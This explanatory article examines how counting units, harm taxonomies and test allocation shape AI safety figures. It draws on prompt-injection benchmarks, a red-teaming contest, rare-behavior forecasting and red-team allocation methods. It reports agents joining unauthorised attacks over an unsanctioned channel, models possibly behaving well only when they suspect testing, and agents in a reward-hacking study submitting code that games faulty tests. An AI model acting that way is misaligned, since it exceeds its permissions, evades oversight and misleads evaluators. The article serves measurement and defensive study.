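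If misconfiguration explains the incidents, a tester planning the next exercise can rely mainly on a verified seal. If the incidents are one failure type, the tester should expect a capable model to try any remaining opening, including ones nobody has thought of. Planning for the second case is safer because the tester still uses a seal but also adds monitoring and limits the damage if the seal fails. Anthropic now uses several such safeguards.

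It is also unclear how much of the fall to 30% would carry over to a real network. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Anthropic found some evidence that training was responsible, but in its simulation the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. If they behaved well only because they suspected a test, the improvement might not last in real use.

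### One incident or 700 agents

METR's investigation of the OpenAI attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The company that appears to have the bigger problem depends on the unit being counted.

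| Unit | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 4 | 1 |
| Runs or agents involved | 7 | About 700 |

Whether the OpenAI incident counts as a single event depends on where one draws the boundaries. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), which argues that AI development is extremely dangerous, describes it as part of a series of agent escapes at OpenAI that began in May.

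About 58% of the agents on the message board took part in the attack. If each had decided independently, the margin of error would be only three percentage points. But the agents were in contact and could sway one another's decisions. Like cars stalled by one power outage, the 700 agents count as roughly one observation when predicting the next attack, though a monitor might have to stop all 700.

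In four of Anthropic's seven runs, all part of one incident, Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. The runs had no contact with one another, so they are better evidence of how Opus 4.7 behaves in that exercise than a single run would be. But all four attacks happened because the exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real company, so they count as one observation of how often exercises contain such a name overlap.

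Incident databases also have to decide where one incident ends. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, a circumstance or a "series of events" that leads to harm, so 700 attacks can fit in one entry. An entry in its monitor need not describe a new attack. For example, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) is about the publication of the August risk report. The separate AI Incident Database treats a new event as a "variant" of an old one if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems. Entry counts in either database are therefore a poor measure of how often AI systems fail.

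State laws use narrower definitions. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, counts an event as a critical safety incident in four cases:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

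Anthropic's four incidents probably don't qualify, since the company reported no injuries and found no attempt at concealment. OpenAI's incident is harder to classify because its agents used an unapproved channel.

The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether "a single incident" kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Ten linked attacks that each cause $200 million in property damage would pass the financial threshold if counted as one incident but not if counted as ten. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York from January 2027.

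### METR's review of the low rating

METR assessed Anthropic's August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October. METR's best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

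The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not. Its comments on a draft led to minor changes, but METR kept its conclusions. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic has since given six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk team and cannot veto what they publish. This should make later reviews more thorough, but it does not answer the criticism of the August report.

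Limited capability is a legitimate basis for an early safety case. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic accepts that early cases may rely heavily on it, and expects to need stronger evidence from monitoring and model behavior as the risk becomes harder to rule out. But if a case rests mainly on limited capability, its reference class is models no more capable than the ones it covers, and each new generation is likely to fall outside that class.

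It is also becoming harder to tell when a model has left that class. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities, although the results were consistent with a roughly normal advance on earlier models. In August, Anthropic said its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in capability (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

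## How the unit of counting changes language-model failure rates

Safety cases also rely on test results, and the same results can give very different failure rates depending on what is counted. Suppose that in one week an AI assistant writes 1,000,000 responses in 200,000 conversations with 50,000 users, and 100 of the responses reveal someone's private data.

| Unit of exposure | Each failure hits a different user | Ten users see all the failures, in 25 conversations |
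|---|---|---|
| Response | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Conversation | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| User | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |

The rate per response is the same whether the failures are spread across many users or concentrated in a few, so it doesn't show how many users saw a failure. An engineer might prefer the concentrated failures, since ten users with ten failures each probably have something in common.

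Testers usually count failures by sample, prompt or behavior. A sample is one output from the model. A tester can draw many samples from one prompt, and can use many prompts to try to elicit one behavior, such as leaking a medical record. Suppose a tester uses 1,000 prompts to try to elicit ten behaviors, and draws 100 samples from each prompt. Five of the prompts produce ten failures each, and together they elicit four of the behaviors. The tester could report that the model failed on 0.05% of samples, 0.5% of prompts or 40% of behaviors.

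### The chance of at least one failure

As in the rule of three, a model that fails with probability $p$ on each independent try gets through $n$ tries safely with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Tries | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
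| 30,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

If a model fails in 1 of every 10,000 responses, someone who reads 20 responses a day has about a 52% chance of seeing at least one failure in a year. At the same rate, a company whose model writes a million responses a day should expect about 100 failures every day.

Repeated tries are often not independent, because some prompts are much more likely to cause a failure than others. Suppose Model A fails on one sample in 10,000 whatever the prompt, while Model B always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest. Over 10,000 prompts drawn at random, each model has a 63% chance of failing at least once. But if someone picks one prompt at random and repeats it 10,000 times, the chance is still 63% for Model A and only 0.01% for Model B. When failure rates differ between prompts, applying the formula to the average rate overstates the chance that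 repeating one prompt will produce a failure. But an attacker who learns from each attempt can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to work than early ones.

### Attempts and behaviors in a red-teaming competition

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for prizes by trying to make AI agents break their own rules. The contest used 22 models and 44 simulated deployments, each with a target behavior, such as a medical clerk's assistant disclosing another patient's records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report by the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and others, gives the contest's success rates in more than one unit.

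| Unit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Attempts | About 3.4% (62,000 of 1.8 million) |
| User sessions | 12.7% on average |
| Target behaviors | 100% for every model |

Readers might think the agents fairly robust if they saw only the first figure, or defenceless if they saw only the last. The 100% figure is little evidence of how hard the attackers had to work. If they had spread their attempts evenly, each model would have faced about 1,860 attempts at each behavior. With that many independent attempts, a success rate of 1 in 620 would give a 95% chance of at least one success. A model that failed a twentieth as often as the average could therefore still have scored close to 100%.

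The session figure depends on which attacks participants chose. Attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for attacks hidden in material the agent read, such as a web page. The overall average was 12.7%, which implies that about a third of sessions used hidden attacks. If half had used them, the average for the same agents would have been 16.4%. OpenAI's o3 joined the competition late, which could also have inflated its rate.

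Gray Swan and its partners then selected 4,700 attacks for a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. One attempt per behavior elicited 20% to 60% of the behaviors, depending on the model, and ten attempts elicited nearly all of them from most models. These rates are much higher than 3.4% because the benchmark contains attacks that had already worked in the competition, while the 1.8 million attempts include the ones that failed. The benchmark is the better guide to what an attacker with a collection of proven attacks could do.

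### Results by number of attempts

Some developers now publish how often prompt injections succeed within different numbers of attempts. Prompt injections are malicious instructions hidden in content that an agent processes. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time within one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

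A simple mixture fits these results well. If 37% of the targets withstood every attack and each attempt on the rest had a 7.5% chance of succeeding, the success rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other mixtures might fit too, and targets that withstood 100 of these attacks might not withstand different ones. Still, the pattern suggests that an attacker who had failed 100 times against one target would have a better chance against another.

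Readers can't work out an attack's chance of success over many attempts from a single score, and not every developer publishes more than that. In a 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, on known attacks, and Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

In July, Anthropic reported that it had retired the benchmark with 100 attempts because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. It now reports a newer Gray Swan benchmark at 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, from September, includes these results:

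| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The most robust model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gave way within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time.

In July, Opus 5's rate at 15 attempts was only 2.0%. Between the July and September reports, the benchmark grew from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804, and Anthropic began testing with classifiers that pass some requests to an older model. On the same test, Fable 5.1's rate was almost four-fifths lower than Opus 5's, but comparing Opus 5's July score with Fable 5.1's September score would show a drop of only half.

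### Attempts and scenarios

Anthropic also uses an automated attacker that makes 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. In July, Anthropic reported that 0.54% of the attempts on Opus 5 had succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. All the successes were in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, the attacker would have been expected to succeed at least once in about nine of the 14 scenarios.

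The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. In Anthropic's September results, two of the 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, each in a different scenario, while five succeeded against Opus 5, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore had the lower failure rate per attempt, but Opus 5 had the lower rate per scenario. Anthropic says that rates this low are indistinguishable from noise, so the results don't support either ranking.

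VentureBeat reports that a single attack attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. An attack success rate for Opus 4.6 therefore needs to specify both the environment and the number of attempts.

Another choice is whether to count failures of the model or of the product. When a classifier flags a cybersecurity risk in a request to Fable 5.1, the product sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. In a September coding test, Anthropic found that 9.26% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. But Opus 4.8 had handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Against a stronger attacker, 57% of attacks succeeded overall, but none of the 2,826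 that Fable 5.1 handled did.

A customer should use the rate for the whole product, since a successful attack does the same damage whichever model was answering. Extra safeguards that inspect incoming content reduced the 57% to 13%. A researcher interested in Fable 5.1 might prefer the zero, but the classifier that routed requests may have sent the attacks most likely to succeed to Opus 4.8. In that case, the zero is weak evidence of how Fable 5.1 would have handled them.

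### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

These tests involve at most a few million attempts, while companies' models may answer billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict failures at that larger scale from each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt produces a specified bad output when someone samples the model. A model can produce no failures on a test of 1,000 prompts even though some of the prompts have elicitation probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and others of practically zero. The highest of these probabilities help predict the highest elicitation probability among the next 100,000 prompts.

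The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability $p$. The tester can sample the prompt many times, or compute the probability that the model gives to one particular text.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them: $\ln(\text{share of prompts scoring above } \psi) = a\psi + b$. The slope $a$ is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
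4. Find the score that only one prompt in $n$ should exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

Setting the share in the third step to $1/n$ gives the forecast for the worst of $n$ prompts:

$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}$$

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. The Gumbel shape gives a straight line here, and Jones and colleagues have reasons to expect it but can't guarantee it.

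The line means that the logarithm of the worst probability shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of every 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of about $10^{-6}$ and the worst of every 1,000 has about $10^{-4}$, the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps doing so, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about $10^{-2.7}$, or 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about $10^{-1.8}$, or 1 in 60. A tester who sampled each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

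The forecast probabilities can also give the chance of at least one bad output when each prompt gets one response:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each prompt. Jones and colleagues found that the total can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause a failure.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base models, they used 100, 500 or 1,000 of a substance's prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the results with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

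| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one bad output, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so 1.7 means a factor of about 50. This seems large for a method that came within a factor of ten of the highest probability 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, which is an advantage if underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

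Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, quotes a more favourable result, in which 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were accurate to within a factor of ten. It also suggests that developers could test a few thousand prompts and forecast the worst case among millions. Checking a forecast requires the larger set too, so the experiments went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean going six orders of magnitude beyond it. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, and it may, but nobody has checked it that far.

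Most of these tests also counted only a very narrow type of failure. To save computation, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one exact sentence or of a key word in it, so a dangerous answer that was worded differently didn't count. In a smaller trial, they sampled full responses to 10,000 prompts and counted any that contained the key word. In three-quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

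A second set of experiments used ordinary instructions instead of attempts at misuse. Jones and colleagues gave a Claude model 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for forecasts based on the bell curve. These errors rose to 14 and 18 points in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast, which are those where no test prompt had made the bad answer more likely than not.

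The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. A sample of recent conversations might satisfy this for ordinary users, at least for a while. But attackers change their prompts in response to the model's behavior, and people find new uses for a more capable model. If one request in a million is of a kind that never appears among the 1,000 test prompts, the line through the ten highest scores contains no information about it. The developer can extend the forecast to more prompts from the same reference class, but not to prompts from another class.

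### Shares and headcounts

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the shares of ChatGPT users and messages that show signs of a mental-health crisis. The estimates cover all such situations, whether the model responds well or badly. The headcounts below are based on 800 million weekly users, the figure given in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

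| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare, and news reports led with the number of people. Both descriptions fit the same data. The share is useful for comparing two versions of ChatGPT or two months with different numbers of users. A health service that wants to know how many people might need help should use the headcount.

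The shares of messages are lower partly because a single message puts a user in the count, even if most of that user's other messages are about something else. For suicide, the two columns also use different definitions. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

The share also depends on the period counted. If 0.15% of people show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the share over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people each week.

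City AM's *ChatGPT* concluded that millions of people were potentially exposed to serious mental-health challenges. The three headcounts add up to almost 3 million, but OpenAI notes that some users appear in more than one category. If the categories overlapped as much as possible, the total would be 1.2 million.

The estimates also depend heavily on the detector. If it wrongly flagged only 0.05% of users as showing signs of psychosis or mania, false alarms would account for 400,000 of the estimated 560,000 cases. The detector could also miss real cases, so the true number might be higher. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the reported figures significantly.

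None of these figures measures how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but without a starting rate, readers can't calculate the new rate or the number of people affected. The updated model gave unsatisfactory responses in 9% of difficult test conversations on these topics. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, so it would be a mistake to apply the 9% to 1.2 million people.

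### When other agents' behavior sets the rate

A failure rate can also depend on what other AI systems are doing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade code that merely satisfied the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, whose cheating rate varied greatly.

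| Condition | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests | 44% |
| In a team, after seeing only honest work | 4% |
| In a team, after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted | 94% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with at least one cheating neighbor | 44% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with no cheating neighbor | 2% |

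In the networks, each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% for those without, so a single rate for a whole network would depend on how many agents had such a neighbor. It would be about 10% if a fifth of them did and 36% if four-fifths did. The share of agents with a cheating neighbor also changes over time, because every agent that starts cheating becomes a cheating neighbor to six others. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

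The formula for the chance of at least one failure applies only to the first round, before agents can see one another's work. In that round, 33% of agents cheated in teams whose members knew how the system accepted code. If they acted independently, a team of four would have an 80% chance of producing at least one cheat. After that, the agents' choices are no longer independent, because most agents that see an accepted cheat copy it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

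The results also depend on the problem and the model. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, although Vaid had planted a cheater there too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But a developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna only on its own might report a rate of 7% and release it into teams where the rate could reach 94%. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work.

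The size of the study depends on the unit of counting. Vaid reports 20,111 agents but counts an agent again in every round it plays. Counting each agent once in the two main multi-round experiments reduces the total to about 12,400. Agents in the same network influence one another, so the sample for predicting whether cheating will spread through a new network is only 12 networks and two problems. Cheating spread on only one of the problems.

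## How categories direct red-teaming effort

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. A red team usually starts from a harm taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm a model might cause, and divides its prompts or staff time among the entries. *AILuminate* (2025), a chatbot benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, has 12 hazard categories with 1,000 prompts in each, so each category gets a twelfth of the testing, however common or serious the hazard is.

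When a red team divides its prompts equally among categories, changing the categories changes how much testing each harm gets. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) groups the same 12 hazards into seven categories for a classifier, a program that flags harmful text. Some hazards were merged because they had too little public training data to stand alone, and others because they share features that the classifier can detect. Privacy and intellectual property became one category because both concern information that should not leak. With 12,000 prompts, those two hazards together would drop from 2,000 prompts to about 1,700. Specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, keeps its own category and would rise from 1,000 to about 1,700. The reasons for merging are sensible for training a classifier, but they have no bearing on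 how much testing a harm deserves.

### One behavior under several headings

*HarmBench* (2024), a widely used set of red-teaming targets, has seven categories based on company usage policies and research on misuse. Many behaviors fall under different headings in the two taxonomies.

| Behavior | Heading in *HarmBench* | Heading in *AILuminate* |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Cybercrime and unauthorised intrusion | Nonviolent crimes |
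| Making illegal drugs | Chemical and biological weapons and drugs | Nonviolent crimes |
| Encouraging suicide | Illegal activities | Suicide and self-harm |
| Encouraging self-harm | Harassment and bullying | Suicide and self-harm |
| Defamation | Misinformation and disinformation | Defamation |

The share of a benchmark that covers hacking can depend heavily on how the benchmark categorizes harms. *AILuminate* lists cybercrime as one of six groups of nonviolent crime, which also include theft, fraud and drug crimes. If those groups split the nonviolent-crime prompts equally, cybercrime would get 1.4% of the whole benchmark. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) drew a random sample of 50 behaviors from *HarmBench*, and seven (14%) were cybercrime. The sample also had 13 copyright violations and three behaviors from "general harm", the category that includes privacy violations.

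Translating between taxonomies can put prompts in the wrong risk class. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats cyber offence and harmful manipulation as separate classes of risk. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, follows the code and lists malware and unauthorised access under "cyber". *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) matches the code's classes to the hazards in *AILuminate*. It pairs cyber offence with intellectual property and privacy violations, and harmful manipulation with nonviolent crimes. A hacking prompt classed as a nonviolent crime would then count as a test of manipulation.

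A harm that is on no list gets no red-teaming effort. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extracted 314 risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, grouped them into 45 broader ones, and checked three benchmarks against those 45. *HarmBench* covered 12, and the most complete benchmark, which combined eight earlier ones, covered 32. All three left out automated decision-making, such as deciding who qualifies for a loan, although European, American and Chinese rules all mention it.

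### How an average hides a weak category

Suppose a model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts in each of 11 of MLCommons' 12 categories, and to 30% of prompts in the other, suicide and self-harm. Its average across categories is 3.4%, and a reader who sees only that average could easily miss that the model fails thirty times as often in one category as in the others. The average also depends on how the red team categorizes self-harm.

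| Self-harm on the list | Categories | Average failure rate | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged with violent crimes | 11 | 2.3% | Good |
| One category | 12 | 3.4% | Fair |
| Split into suicide, self-injury and disordered eating | 14 | 7.2% | Poor |

Every row shows the same model. Each category gets the same number of prompts, and the merged category splits its prompts equally between its two halves. The grades follow *AILuminate*'s rules, which compare a model with a reference system, assumed here to fail on 2% of prompts in every category.

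*AILuminate* also grades each hazard separately, and the category containing self-harm would get a Poor grade in all three rows. A buyer who reads only the overall grade would miss this. Even the separate grades can mislead, because the benchmark assigns each failure to the category of the prompt. If a prompt about defamation produces help with fraud, the failure is recorded under defamation.

A broad category can also obscure a weakness in one part of it. Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models and found that they refused requests for hate speech more consistently than anything else. But when they divided hate speech by target, they found that many models seldom refused requests aimed at people's occupation, gender or genetic information, while all the models mostly refused requests about age. A red team that saw only the broad category might have moved its effort elsewhere.

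Dropping a category also changes the average failure rate. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) left out the copyright items in *HarmBench* because even the models it treated as its standard of good behavior did badly on them. The paper discloses this and plausibly attributes the poor results to having few good copyright examples in its training data. The effect could still be large. If copyright made up 26% of the items, as in the sample of 50, and a model failed on 60% of those items and 5% of the rest, leaving copyright out would cut the failure rate from 19% to 5%.

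### Testing with and without classes

Software engineers have long disagreed about whether partition testing, which divides tests among classes, finds more failures than drawing tests at random. One textbook recommended random testing for a program's final tests in 1978, and another called it probably the poorest method of all in 1979.

As with repeated tries in general, $n$ random tests of a program that fails on a share $\theta$ of its inputs find at least one failure with probability $1-(1-\theta)^n$. If the tester instead runs $n_i$ tests in each class $i$, where the failure rate is $\theta_i$, the chance is

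$$1-\prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{n_i}$$

Suppose a model fails on 1% of inputs and the red team can run 100 tests. If the team picks inputs at random, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure. Now suppose the team divides the inputs into a small class containing 2% of them and a large class containing the rest.

| Tests in small class / large class | Failures fill half of the small class | Failures are spread through the large class |
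|---|---|---|
| Random over all inputs | 63% | 63% |
| 50 / 50 | Nearly 100% | 40% |
| 2 / 98 | 75% | 63% |

Splitting the tests evenly between the two classes works better than random testing if the failures are in the small class. If the failures must be in one class or the other, an even split is the better choice when the team puts the chance that they are in the small class above about 39%.

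In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) investigated why simulations had shown so little benefit from dividing inputs into classes. They varied an earlier simulation in many ways, and random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. Partition testing did clearly better only when they built in small classes with high failure rates. It mattered much less whether the inputs within a class behaved alike, which testers usually aim for. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on parts of a program likely to be faulty, such as code by the least experienced programmer or code that someone changed late. For a language model, a red team might concentrate on a newly added tool or a language with little safety training.

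Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, studied the question mathematically. They proved that partition testing is never worse than random testing if the classes are of equal size and get equal numbers of tests. Later work extended this to classes of any size, provided that each gets tests in proportion to its size. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, explain the result with an equivalent failure rate, at which random testing would do exactly as well as the partition:

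$$\rho = 1-\prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{n_i/n}$$

With proportional allocation, the product is a weighted geometric mean of the classes' success rates. A geometric mean can't exceed the arithmetic mean, which here is $1-\theta$, so $\rho$ is at least $\theta$. No other allocation guarantees this regardless of where the failures are. But this only ensures that the method does no worse than random testing, and the gains may be small. In one set of programs with planted errors, the most refined version of the method improved on random testing by an average of 7.5%.

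Exact proportions are often impossible because a class can't get a fraction of a test. In that case, Chen and colleagues recommend giving every class one test, then giving each further test to whichever class has had the fewest tests for its size. They stress that this assumes the tester knows nothing about where the failures are. Gutjahr (1999) showed that partition testing does better relative to random testing when failure rates are uncertain than when they are fixed. In the example, if the two possibilities are equally likely, the even split finds a failure 70% of the time.

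These results concern finding failures, not showing that they are rare. According to Hamlet and Taylor, passing one test in each of 100 classes is about as strong evidence that failures are rare as passing 100 random tests. The rule of three therefore still limits what a red team can conclude from finding no failures, however carefully it chose its categories.

### Allocating tests by size, variability and severity

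Proportional allocation is a poor guide for the worst harms, because very few users ask for help with weapons. Another method comes from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who showed in 1934 how to estimate an average as precisely as possible from a fixed number of observations. Neyman allocation gives more tests to classes that are large or variable. For a class with a share $W_i$ of all cases and a failure rate $p_i$, the number of tests is

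$$n_i \propto W_i\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

The square root is largest when half of the tests fail. It is small when nearly all of them pass, since a few tests are then enough to show that the class adds little to the average. To estimate expected harm instead of the failure rate, the red team can multiply each term by a severity weight. With 1,000 tests and some invented figures, the methods give very different plans:

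| Category | Share of risky requests | Failure rate | Severity weight | Proportional | Neyman | Neyman with severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 60% | 10% | 1 | 600 | 766 | 327 |
| Fraud | 39% | 2% | 1 | 390 | 232 | 99 |
| Weapons | 1% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 574 |

Neyman allocation gives weapons a single test. That is correct for estimating the overall failure rate, because weapons add only 0.001 percentage points to a rate of about 6.8%, but it is far too few for anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe. With severity weights, weapons get 57% of the tests. This is much more than their 13% share of the expected harm, because rare and severe failures are hard to measure. Even those 574 tests have only a 44% chance of finding at least one weapons failure. The allocation also depends heavily on the weight given to weapons, which is a matter of judgement. If a weapons failure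 counted as 100 times as bad as a harassment failure instead of 1,000 times, weapons would get 119 tests.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) finds a similar conflict when developers decide whether to accept a model update. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the average change, but it can neglect the prompts where the update could do the most damage. The developer may then need much more data to conclude that the update is safe.

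Neyman allocation also depends on knowing the failure rates that the red team is trying to discover. One solution is to estimate them with a pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which concerns checking a model's answers for errors, starts with ten checks in each class and uses the results to allocate the rest. If all ten answers in a class were right, the estimated variability would be zero and the class would get no further checks. The method therefore adds half an error and half a correct answer to every class, so ten correct answers give an estimated error rate of 4.5%. *TS-Neyman* (2026) updates the allocation after every observation. It recommends a minimum number of tests for each class, and measures for subgroups that the evaluator chooses in advance.

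The gain in precision can be modest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small model to predict where a larger model's results on a multiple-choice test would vary most. Compared with random sampling, this reduced the average squared error by about 16%, while equal and proportional allocation each reduced it by about 9%. For a red team worried about severe harms, that improvement probably matters less than how the team weights severity.

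### Search that follows the failures

Many automated red teams don't fix their allocation in advance. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe a system from Microsoft Research in which one model writes attacks, another responds and a third judges the response. The system tests each of 12 risk categories once. It then chooses many of its later categories by Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible failure rate for every category and tests the one with the highest draw. For a category with $f$ failures in $n$ tests, the draw comes from the distribution

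$$\text{Beta}(f+1,\; n-f+1)$$

The average draw is 33% for a category with three failures in ten tests and 2.9% for one with two failures in 100. It is 50% for an untested category, so the system still tests categories with little data. The formula counts all failures equally, though Zhang and colleagues score severity separately when ranking their findings. A category with frequent mild failures will therefore get more tests than one with rare severe failures.

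The list of categories still affects where the effort goes. Before any results come in, each of 12 categories has a one in 12 chance of being chosen. If someone divides one of them into five, the red team has a five in 16 chance of choosing one of its parts, so the original category's expected share of the effort rises from 8% to 31%. If that category turns out to be robust, the results will eventually correct this, but only after the red team has used some of its tests there.

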